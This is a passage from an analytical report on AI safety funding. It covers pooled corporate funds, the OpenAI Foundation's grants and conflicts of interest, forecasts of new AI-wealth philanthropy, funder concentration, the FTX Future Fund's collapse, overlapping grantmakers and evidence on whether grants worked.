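The Forum may not choose many more grantees. It says the whole fund is $12 million, and the two rounds came to about $9.2 million. That leaves at most $2.8 million before running costs, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow research projects. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

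The fund's promise of independence lasted only as long as Meridian managed the fund. The companies could have kept that promise by handing the fund to another outside organisation when Meridian closed.

### The Alignment Project

In Britain, companies pay into a similar pool, but a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, runs it. The £27 million Alignment Project combines public money with gifts from philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and expert advice. The research covers economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, so the Alignment Project can draw people from these established fields into AI safety.

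OpenAI joined in February 2026 with $7.5 million, about a fifth of the pool. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money would not influence how the institute chooses projects. This is fairly credible, because OpenAI was adding to a programme the institute had already designed. If the whole pool went to the 60 grants the institute announced, refusing OpenAI's money would have meant about 12 fewer grants.

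Even with this arrangement, the institute's staff face some pressure to stay on good terms with leading AI companies, whoever pays for the grants. The institute also tests those companies' models, and it can do that properly only if they give it access. Outsiders can't judge how much the pool depends on companies as a group, because the institute has not published what each backer gave.

Other companies have offered goods and services as well as cash. According to Manifund, the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is several times the value of the Alignment Project, but researchers can't use computing power to pay their living costs, and the $250 million figure depends on the price NVIDIA sets. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has a $5 million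 safety fund that can pay for its own experts' time. The fund excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, presumably including Mercor's competitors.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could give far more than either pool. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit received 26% of the company and its board stayed in charge of the business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the stake at the end of 2025 consisted of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

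The foundation had given very little to AI safety before that. In 2024 it granted $7.6 million, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave away about $41 million, nearly all of it to 208 community non-profits.

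Its promises have grown much faster than the public record of its safety grants.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion, with no deadline | Curing diseases and AI resilience | none named |
| March 2026 | at least $1 billion over a year | All programmes | none named |
| June 2026 | more than $130 million | AI resilience | no list published by 1 November |
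| September 2026 | more than $125 million | Public data for health research | several named |
| October 2026 | $50 million | Community non-profits | all 163 named |

The foundation uses the term "AI resilience" for preparing society for the risks of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He wants independent institutions that can evaluate models, as well as public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely.

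The programme is broader than what most of the field's funders mean by AI safety. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 covers all four areas. If each got an equal share, model safety would receive about $62 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round.

The foundation does seem to be spending. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from 4 December, reports that it approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million. But the total covers every programme, so it doesn't show how much went to safety. The foundation named its community grantees and some of its health grantees within the same few months, so it doesn't generally keep grantees secret. Some security grants may need to stay confidential, but that would hardly explain withholding the whole list.

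According to Manifund, the foundation has not published a way to apply for AI safety funding, and by November it had named only three people on its resilience team. It was advertising for a programme officer in model safety. Until the team grows, it will probably fund only people it already knows, which rules out the Warsaw engineers.

The foundation's wealth also creates an unusually direct conflict of interest. Suppose it pays an independent group to test OpenAI's models, and the group finds a flaw that lowers the company's value by 1%. At the end-of-2025 valuation, the foundation would lose $1.67 billion, more than it planned to give away in a year. Coefficient Giving avoids a similar problem by donating its shares in AI safety companies to a malaria charity. The OpenAI Foundation could still fund the tests, and its mission gives it reason to. But Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both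 the foundation and the company, and several of the foundation's senior staff came from OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other non-profits have raised concerns about the foundation's independence and accountability.

The foundation could weaken its conflict of interest by gradually selling its shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, but it would then own less of the company it is supposed to keep to its mission.

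### A forecast of $37 billion a year

The OpenAI Foundation supplies more than half the money in a widely shared forecast of new giving. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that AI wealth would soon add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors want to spend, on all causes. Nan Ransohoff called the calculation napkin maths. It adds three pools of money:

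- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, so the pledge was worth 0.8 × 0.13 × $900 billion, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have put shares into donor-advised funds, and the company matches their gifts. An earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion used a valuation of $350 billion. Ransohoff raised it to $60 billion, which is less than the rise in the valuation would justify.

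The total is $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it each year, they give $37 billion, about 6% of what Americans now give to charity. For the higher figure, Ransohoff assumes that both companies double in value and that the donors spend 15% a year because they are worried about AI. That comes to $111 billion, which she rounds down to about $100 billion.

Critics mostly accept the size of the fortunes and question the 10% figure. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who points out that very rich people usually give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent 10% or more.

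Allardice's percentage is a share of everything a person owns, while Ransohoff's is a share of money already promised or given to charity. The 1.2% should therefore apply to the founders' whole fortune, which was about $117 billion in May. That would produce $1.4 billion a year instead of $9 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's money already belongs to a charity, so its recent pace is a better guide. At $1 billion in eight months, it would approve $1.5 billion a year instead of $22 billion.

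In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated the estimate. Berger found 10% plausible but warned that everything depends on the value of two volatile companies. He also suspects the foundation will eventually become a private foundation, which must usually pay out 5% a year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion a year, several times what it gives now.

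Reich was more worried about donor-advised funds. Donors get the full tax benefit as soon as they put money in, but no law sets a date by which the money must reach a working charity. The firms that hold the accounts earn fees on what stays there. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, well above most foundations. Reich answered that a lot of money can still sit idle, since the average would also be 20% if one donor gave away 40% of an account each year and another with the same balance gave nothing. He expects many of the new donors to be young and busy, and so tempted to wait.

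Reich also said the forecast could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money.

Anthropic has since gone public, selling 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026. The first day's trading valued it at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The table repeats Ransohoff's calculation with that valuation and leaves OpenAI's unchanged. The "slow giving" column uses the May valuations with the lower rates above, and assumes that employees give 1.2% of their pool each year.

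| Source of money | Assets in May | Giving at 10% a year | Slow giving, per year | Assets after the flotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $22B | $1.5B | $220B |
| Anthropic's founders | $90B | $9B | $1.4B | $182B |
| Anthropic's employees | $60B | $6B | $0.7B | $117B |
| Total | $370B | $37B | $3.6B | $519B |

At 10% a year, the new total would produce about $52 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because new share issues will have reduced the percentage the founders own.

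The share price fell below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but by 4 December it was about 45% above $83. Between those two prices, the value of the founders' pledge rose from roughly $156 billion to $226 billion. That increase is nearly 40 times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026.

A higher share price makes the pledges worth more, but it doesn't send any money to charity. Companies commonly stop staff from selling shares for some months after a flotation, so large gifts may not arrive until well into 2027. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* questions whether founders and employees will honour promises they made before they could sell. The same essay reports that 75 OpenAI employees have already sold the maximum of $30 million each in a single share sale,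 or $2.25 billion in total. How much of that they gave away isn't known.

For AI safety, the share of the money that goes to the field matters as much as the total. If these donors gave $37 billion a year, 5% of it would match Manifund's estimate of all AI safety giving in 2026. In the slow case, matching that estimate would take about half of everything they gave. These donors care unusually strongly about AI, but half would be a lot to expect, especially since the OpenAI Foundation also has large programmes in health and community work.

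### Refusing the money or limiting its influence

The Astralis Foundation has decided not to take money from major AI companies or their employees. This caution suits a foundation that funds policy and field-building in Europe and Asia, including China. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. The foundation is also considering grants for oversight of AI companies. A group that calls for inspections of OpenAI would be easy to attack if its funder's money came from OpenAI or a rival.

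The policy hasn't stopped Astralis from growing. In an August 2026 job advertisement cited by Manifund, the foundation said it had mobilised more than $60 million that year, after raising and spending about $30 million in its first 18 months. But the policy may cost it money later. On Ransohoff's May figures, Anthropic's employees could give $6 billion a year, and 1% of that would match the $60 million.

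The rule also leaves a gap, at least in Manifund's summary, which doesn't mention investors. An engineer with $2 million of Anthropic shares couldn't donate, but someone with $500 million of shares who had never worked there apparently could. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since an employee has colleagues and a manager to please. But the investor would lose far more money if a new law hurt the company.

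People who favour taking company money can point to the roughly 12 grants that OpenAI's gift could pay for in Britain. They can also argue that companies that create a risk should help pay to manage it, and that refusing their gifts leaves the cost to a few philanthropists. OpenAI argues that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

Whether this money is worth the risk depends on the safeguards. An outside body can choose the grantees, as in the Alignment Project. The grant agreement can let researchers publish without the donor's approval. The donor can also pay in advance, because a group that already has three years of funding can criticise its donor and still pay its staff. A group can also limit how much of its budget comes from any one company.

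These protections work better for technical research than for policy. If a company pays for a test of its model, other researchers can repeat the test. A think tank's recommendation rests on judgement, so readers can't check in the same way whether the funding influenced it. Courses fall in between. If OpenAI paid for the Warsaw engineers' course and the engineers left out a week on regulation because they ran short of time, students could reasonably suspect that the funding was the reason.

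Gifts from employees raise some of the same problems, but usually less severely. A company can make its next grant depend on good relations, and its policy staff may be lobbying against the grantee's proposals. An employee gives personal money and may disagree with the company. A group with hundreds of donors is also unlikely to depend much on any one employee.

Employees still have a financial interest. Suppose an Anthropic engineer owns $20 million of shares and gives $1 million to a think tank, which then proposes a law that would reduce the company's value by 10%. If the law passed, the engineer would lose $2 million, twice the gift. The conflict is smaller if the engineer has already moved most of the shares into a donor-advised fund and the fund has sold them, because the think tank's proposals can no longer affect the value of that money.

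A group with 50 donors is also less protected than it seems if they all work for the same company, because it can lose most of them in one bad year for the company's shares. International development charities had a similar problem in 2025, when the American government's aid agency collapsed. Geneva Global warns charities against relying too heavily on the new AI donors.

Anthropic's matching programme makes it harder to treat gifts from employees and companies differently. If the company matched an employee's $50,000 gift one to one, the charity would receive $100,000, half from Anthropic. A group that accepts gifts from employees but not from companies would have to turn down the company's $50,000 or change its rule.

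## Shared donors, shared people and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Manifund's Trace database covers more than 800 funders of AI safety, but a few of them supply most of the money. Some funders that look separate get their money from the same couple or rely on the same people's judgement.

### Thirteen funders, or about three

Economists have a simple way to measure how concentrated a market is. Take each funder's share of the money, square it, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

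*N* = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

If four funders give 25% each, the squares of their shares add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and *N* is 4. If one of the four gives 97% and the others give 1% each, *N* is about 1.06. *N* is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. The sum of the squares is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder.

The table applies the formula to the giving that Manifund expected in 2026.

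| Funder | Expected 2026 giving | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000M | 54.0% | 0.2916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 13.5% | 0.0182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 10.8% | 0.0117 |
| Macroscopic | $100M | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Astralis Foundation | $100M | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 3.5% | 0.0012 |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2.4% | 0.0006 |
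| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| The other five together | $53M | 2.9% | 0.0002 |
| Total | $1,852M | 100% | 0.330 |

Since 1 ÷ 0.330 is about 3.0, funding from the thirteen funders is as concentrated as if three funders had given equal amounts. The same calculation gives a little under two for 2025, because Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the listed money. On paper, the field has become less dependent on one funder.

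Counting by donor instead of by organisation changes the answer. Moskovitz also pays for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The second row below adds that money to Coefficient Giving's, combines Tallinn's gifts to the two programmes, and removes the roughly $17 million that the list may count twice.

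| Assumption | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|
| Manifund's figures as they stand | 3.0 |
| Each donor's money grouped together, double counting removed | 2.8 |
| The same, but a fifth of Coefficient Giving's money comes from many small donors | 4.1 |
| The OpenAI Foundation left out | 2.4 |
| The OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Astralis give half of what Manifund expects | 2.4 |
| Only the seven funders that take applications | 1.3 |

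The third row is probably too optimistic, because most of the outside money Coefficient Giving has attracted so far went to global health. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for much of the improvement since 2025, though it has not yet named its AI safety grantees.

The last row comes closest to the position of an unknown team. Six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and a seventh, Coefficient Giving, takes applications through open calls. Coefficient Giving accounts for 88% of the money these seven expect to give. That share overstates its importance to applicants, because most of its grants never go through an open call. But a newcomer rejected by Coefficient Giving can't simply turn to Macroscopic or Astralis, which find grantees themselves.

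First grants come from a different and much smaller group of funders. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together expected to give about $23 million. Their shares are as concentrated as if the money came from 2.6 funders of equal size, though much of BlueDot's money comes from Good Ventures.

### The FTX Future Fund

The field has already lost a large funder within a few days. Sam Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire by founding FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. It funded work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, had once run the Long-Term Future Fund alone.

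The Future Fund gave money in several ways. It held an open call, made grants that its staff had found, and gave budgets to regrantors, of whom there were perhaps 100 to 200. By September 2022 it had committed about $160 million. According to *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, many of these grants expanded the effective altruist and longtermist communities and their influence on how other people think about AI. (Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future.)

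The Future Fund (2022) also ran an essay contest with prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about advanced AI, such as when it would arrive and how likely people were to lose control of it.

In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

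Grantees who had hired staff or left jobs because of those promises lost income they had planned on. Some who had already received money might have to return it, because American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover some of the payments it made before it failed, including gifts, and share the money among its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, later agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it and its American sister charity had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In October 2023 the bankruptcy managers asked a court for records of $6.5 million that FTX entities had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building charity.

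Suppose the Future Fund had promised a new training programme $300,000 and paid the first $100,000, and the founders had spent $60,000 of that by November. They would have lost the unpaid $200,000. If the bankruptcy managers then demanded the first payment back, the founders would have owed $100,000 with $40,000 in the bank. Asking for all the money in advance can protect a grantee against a broken promise, but here it would have exposed the programme to a larger demand for repayment.

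Other funders filled only part of the gap. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees but paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it reconsidered how good a grant had to be. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its threshold for making grants. The collapse also hurt people who had never applied to FTX, because they now had to compete with FTX's applicants for other funders' grants.

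Replacement funding could be much smaller than the original, as it was for the Future Fund's essay contest. Open Philanthropy started its own contest because many people had already spent time on their entries, as *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* acknowledged. It offered a total of $225,000 across six prizes (Open Philanthropy, 2023), less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest single prize.

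The regrantors had made the Future Fund look less centralised than it was. More than a hundred people could choose grants, so an applicant who failed to convince one could try another. But they were all giving away the same fortune, and they lost their budgets together. The many staff and evaluators who now give away Moskovitz's money would also lose their budgets together if he and Tuna stopped giving.

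Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, cite the Bankman-Fried scandal as evidence that relying on a few rich donors leaves a movement exposed to whatever happens to them. They recommend a broader base of support. A sudden bankruptcy followed by demands for repayment is much less likely with Good Ventures, which already holds about $10 billion for charity, than it was with Bankman-Fried, whose promises depended on a company that had misused its customers' deposits. The more realistic dangers are that Good Ventures' assets fall in value or that the couple who fund it change their minds, and grantees would probably have some warning.

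### The same people at several funders

Beckstead's move from the Long-Term Future Fund to the Future Fund was not unusual. The field has few experienced grantmakers, and they often work for several funders at once or move between them. The table lists some of these people, based on Manifund's bulletin and the funders' own accounts.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Helped develop the S-process; sat on the Long-Term Future Fund's committee; runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates for it |
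| Caleb Parikh | Led the Long-Term Future Fund; advises the Transformative AI Fund; evaluates for Lightcone Commons |
| Lowe Lundin | Led AI grantmaking at Astralis; heads the Transformative AI Fund; evaluates for Lightcone Commons |
| JueYan Zhang | Runs the tactical fund; approves speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund; advises Schmidt Sciences |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Has evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund; evaluates for Lightcone Commons |
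| Scott Alexander | Runs ACX Grants; has evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund; evaluates for Lightcone Commons |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Regrantor on Manifund; runs the Falcon Fund; reviewed for grantmaking.ai |
| Michael Belinsky | Led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme; left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026 |

These connections help when people pass on facts. Suppose Lundin visits the Warsaw engineers' course and finds that thirty students turned up and the accounts are in order. Lundin can tell the other evaluators at Lightcone Commons, who don't need to check again but can still decide for themselves whether such courses are worth funding.

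Sharing a verdict is riskier, because funders can copy refusals just as reviewers on a public board can copy endorsements. Suppose each of five funders has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If four of them follow the first, the chance is 30%, but an outsider sees five refusals in both cases. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that its managers deferred to other people's impressions of applicants.

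When funders share an evaluator who is sceptical of a project, each funder's rules determine how much that person can harm its chances. If Lundin dislikes the engineers' plan, the Transformative AI Fund will probably turn it down, but any of the other fourteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons can still recommend it.

Few applicants used to be refused by several funders, because few applied to more than one. Bergal, who worked for both the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, once estimated that only about 10% of the fund's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Shared forms are changing that. Lightcone Commons imported the fund's live applications, so a team can now reach more funders with one document, though more funders will also see a poor application.

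The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, may be a case of funders following one another. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all turned it down, and it stopped operating in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, believes that one person lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that the funders gave this far too much weight. He also published some of the funders' explanations. In one, an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to knowing little about Washington and deferring mainly to people who worked there.

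The refusals may also have been sound. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it doubted the group's political skills and thought its lobbying record too weak. One commenter argued that it is risky to fund an organisation every other large funder has rejected, because funders often know things they don't want to say in public. That is a good reason for a small donor to be cautious, but when funders keep their reasons private, an applicant may never learn of a false rumour, let alone correct it.

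### A census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe thought the grantmakers' similar careers were part of the problem. In 2025 he used public profiles to look up the people who chose AI safety grants at the five funders that had refused his group. Where he could, he counted only those working on AI governance. He classed someone as an expert in political advocacy if they had worked in politics or government for several years and had at some point tried directly to persuade others to adopt a position.

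He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one gave him

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5.

A similar calculation gave the equivalent of 19 people with academic-style research backgrounds, or nearly four for every advocate. He had also estimated that American AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and he suspected that grantmakers were funding the kind of work they knew best.

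The ratio of researchers to advocates ranges from about 2 to 1, if all five borderline cases count as advocates, to almost 9 to 1, if they all count as researchers. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, but that doesn't prove that the grantmakers' backgrounds caused their choices. The law limits how much charities can spend on lobbying, and some grantmakers may have studied the case for advocacy and rejected it. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer, because his own group had just lost its funding.

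In a second census, Green-Lowe looked for people who had chosen grants at an established foundation outside effective altruism. He found none among those working on AI safety. He had spent five years reviewing applications for homelessness services, where judges scored each proposal against published criteria. He wanted AI safety funders to do the same. When a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, he answered with scoring guides from several American foundations.

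Habryka objected that very few qualified people want to choose grants full time. A part-time grantmaker takes as long to vet as a full-time one, but works perhaps a quarter of the hours and tends to leave sooner. Another grantmaker warned that public complaints like this would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Green-Lowe suggested hiring general grantmakers from ordinary foundations and having part-time experts advise them on technical details. That would suit a fund that pays for courses and fellowships, since judging a budget or a teaching plan takes less knowledge of AI than judging a research proposal.

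### Whether the money shaped the ideas

Scholars have made the broader criticism that a small group of funders influenced what the whole field believes. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in the *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, questioned whether governments and companies should look to AI safety for answers. Campos and Schiff credit them with describing the field as a "near-monoculture". The editorial is one page long, so it has little room for evidence.

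Campos and Schiff give a longer history, drawn from published sources, in which people from the transhumanist and rationalist movements wrote the field's early texts and effective altruists later brought the money. They argue that the $330 million Open Philanthropy had granted by 2023 let it act on its strategic preferences in many ways, from training young researchers to founding institutions. They also suggest that close friendships between funders and people at AI companies could make funders reluctant to support work hostile to those companies, but they don't name a grant that a funder refused for this reason. Their chapter has some factual slips, such as calling OpenAI a subsidiary of Microsoft.

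Some of the funders share a concern with extreme risks but disagree about what to do. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws, off-switches and committees that could veto dangerous projects. Macroscopic is interested in cooperation between AI systems and in their welfare.

*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at field-building itself. Starting in spring 2022, the team identified the research, community projects, fellowships and institutions that funders were paying for, then described what this money had produced. They found close networks that sustained themselves through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

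This suggests how money could shape beliefs without any funder demanding agreement. Ahmed observed that more and more newcomers had no connection to effective altruism, but still had to pass through institutions that effective altruists had built. The Warsaw engineers might take a BlueDot course, get career advice from 80,000 Hours and discuss their plan on LessWrong before they met a funder. By then they would probably describe their work in terms that grantmakers liked, and might have dropped the parts that seemed out of place.

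But a study that starts from funded projects will tend to find a culture that resembles its funders. To show that the money changed what people believed, the team would have needed to also examine rejected proposals or compare funded researchers with unfunded ones. They also began the study just as the Future Fund was spending unusually freely, with prize pools as high as $1 million.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of grants and publications, found that funding and scientific attention rarely coincided. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. If that is right, researchers don't simply work on whatever gets funded. But the grant figure looks far too low, since Timaeus alone received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

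Making research easier for outsiders to challenge can limit the effects of a shared outlook. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their materials and let others verify their claims. That could expose weak results, but a project that never received money because every funder found its premise strange would still need a funder with different premises.

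### New money from outside the circle

One possible source of that money is Humanity AI, a coalition that ten established American foundations announced in October 2025. It plans to spend $500 million over five years. Its members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and Omidyar Network. They pay into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

Humanity AI announced its first $18 million in May 2026, according to *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (Cummings, 2026). This consists of $5 million for ten grantees at $500,000 each, $3 million for a programme of public discussion led by the research institute Data & Society, and $10 million for a later open call. Cummings mentions twelve grantees but names ten, and only ten fits the total.

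If all of Humanity AI's money counted as AI safety funding, it would add $100 million a year and raise the equivalent number of equal-sized funders from 3.0 to 3.3. But its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and it defines security to include automated lending decisions as well as advanced AI. None of its first grantees is a technical AI safety lab. One is the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, has criticised the AI safety movement's focus on extinction. If a fifth of the money went to work that AI safety funders would recognise as AI safety, the number would rise only to 3.1.

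Humanity AI therefore does more to widen the debate about AI than to rescue existing AI safety groups. A policy organisation that works on both present harms and extreme risks could gain a funder with no ties to effective altruism. The Warsaw engineers probably could not get a grant, because the first ones went to American organisations with a record of work on AI and society.

The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin would suit them much better. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it over three to seven years. He runs it through a foundation that he and his sister, Lisa Beckers, started in 2023. The foundation's earlier grantees include Apollo Research and Safe AI Germany. The fund supports individuals and new organisations anywhere, on subjects including cybersecurity and loss of control over AI. Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three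 pages, and the fund aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call.

At €7 million to €17 million a year, the fund barely changes how concentrated the field's money is overall, but it matters much more to people seeking a first grant. Adding its expected $10 million to the three main small-grant funders would raise that group from the equivalent of 2.6 equal-sized funders to 3.6, although some of its money will go to larger organisations. The fund has not published grant sizes or a yearly budget.

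Governments are also spending more on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that their spending overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes and research agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union entered the field. Manifund's totals leave out most government funding, so they overstate how far researchers depend on private donors. This money is harder to use for field-building, and the organisers of an evening course, for instance, have no obvious place to apply. AI Forge, a joint programme of two American government agencies, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year of research.

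Some announced money also never arrives. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it would give AI safety $20 million a year. According to Manifund, the plan seems not to have gone ahead, and the fund has removed it from its website. Beckers' commitment is firmer because his foundation has been making grants since 2023, but it also depends on one technology investor.

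## What is known about whether the grants worked

AI safety funders can usually say where their money went, but they know much less about what it changed. Most of the evidence consists of grantees' reports on their own progress and funders' accounts of grants they chose. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between people who won early field-building grants and similar applicants who were turned down.

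### Twenty grants and one success

EA Funds expects the results of early grants to follow a power law, with a few results far larger than all the others. In an invented example, a fund makes 20 grants of $40,000, or $800,000 in total. One grantee starts a training programme that a well-informed donor would value at $4 million. The other 19 projects are worth $200,000 between them. If none of these projects would have happened without the fund, the fund produced $4.2 million of value.

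Now suppose the programme's founder had a 70% chance of finding the money elsewhere. On average, the fund can claim only 30% of the programme's value:

0.3 × $4,000,000 + $200,000 = $1,400,000

| Chance the founder would have found the money anyway | Value the fund can claim | Value per dollar granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.2 million | $5.25 |
| 70% | $1.4 million | $1.75 |
| 90% | $0.6 million | $0.75 |

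The programme is equally good in every row, but if the chance that another funder would have paid for it is 90%, the fund has achieved less than it spent. Nobody can observe this chance directly. The founder can guess, but may not know which other funders would have said yes. As with Timaeus, an earlier start also has some value.

Luck makes it hard to compare funds by their results. If each grant has a 5% chance of a large success, a fund that makes 20 grants will have no large successes 36% of the time. A better fund, with a 10% chance per grant, will still have none 12% of the time. The weaker fund will have at least as many successes as the better one in about 39% of cases, so a donor who judged them on 20 grants each could easily drop the wrong one.

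Waiting for more results makes a grant easier to judge, but it can take years. In late 2021, ACX Grants gave $20,000 to the founders of Manifold, a prediction market. A reviewer one year later would have found a forecasting website. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* points out that the same team has since created Manifund. Manifund now distributes millions of dollars a year.

Several funders may also claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, according to Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). He thinks Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. It might not exist without the earlier grant either. Both can be true, but a donor who added up the two funders' achievements would count Apollo twice.

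### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees

The most systematic follow-up of the fund, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), is more than five years old. It covers grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which by then had had at least two years to produce results. Nuño Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google and two forums, contacted a few of them, and compared what he found with what he thought the grant should have achieved. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

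| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If all six unclear cases had gone well, the share would be 74%. Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, so the search turned up the least information about some of the larger grants. Some grantees with no visible results turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find work, although Sempere had first suspected that such grantees had produced nothing.

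The ratings measure success against expectations, so they are a poor guide to how much good the money did. Robert Miles received $39,000 for his videos on AI risk, and average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected and estimated that it cost about 7 cents a view. But he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor, which a field-building funder would most want to know.

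A $50,000 grant for a community hub in Moscow was closer to ordinary field-building. The hub's founder reported that the money had kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and attracted 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere judged that the grant had gone as well as expected, relying largely on the founder's account. He noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed tended to do better. This pattern is useful for choosing grants, but such grantees may also be the most likely to find money elsewhere.

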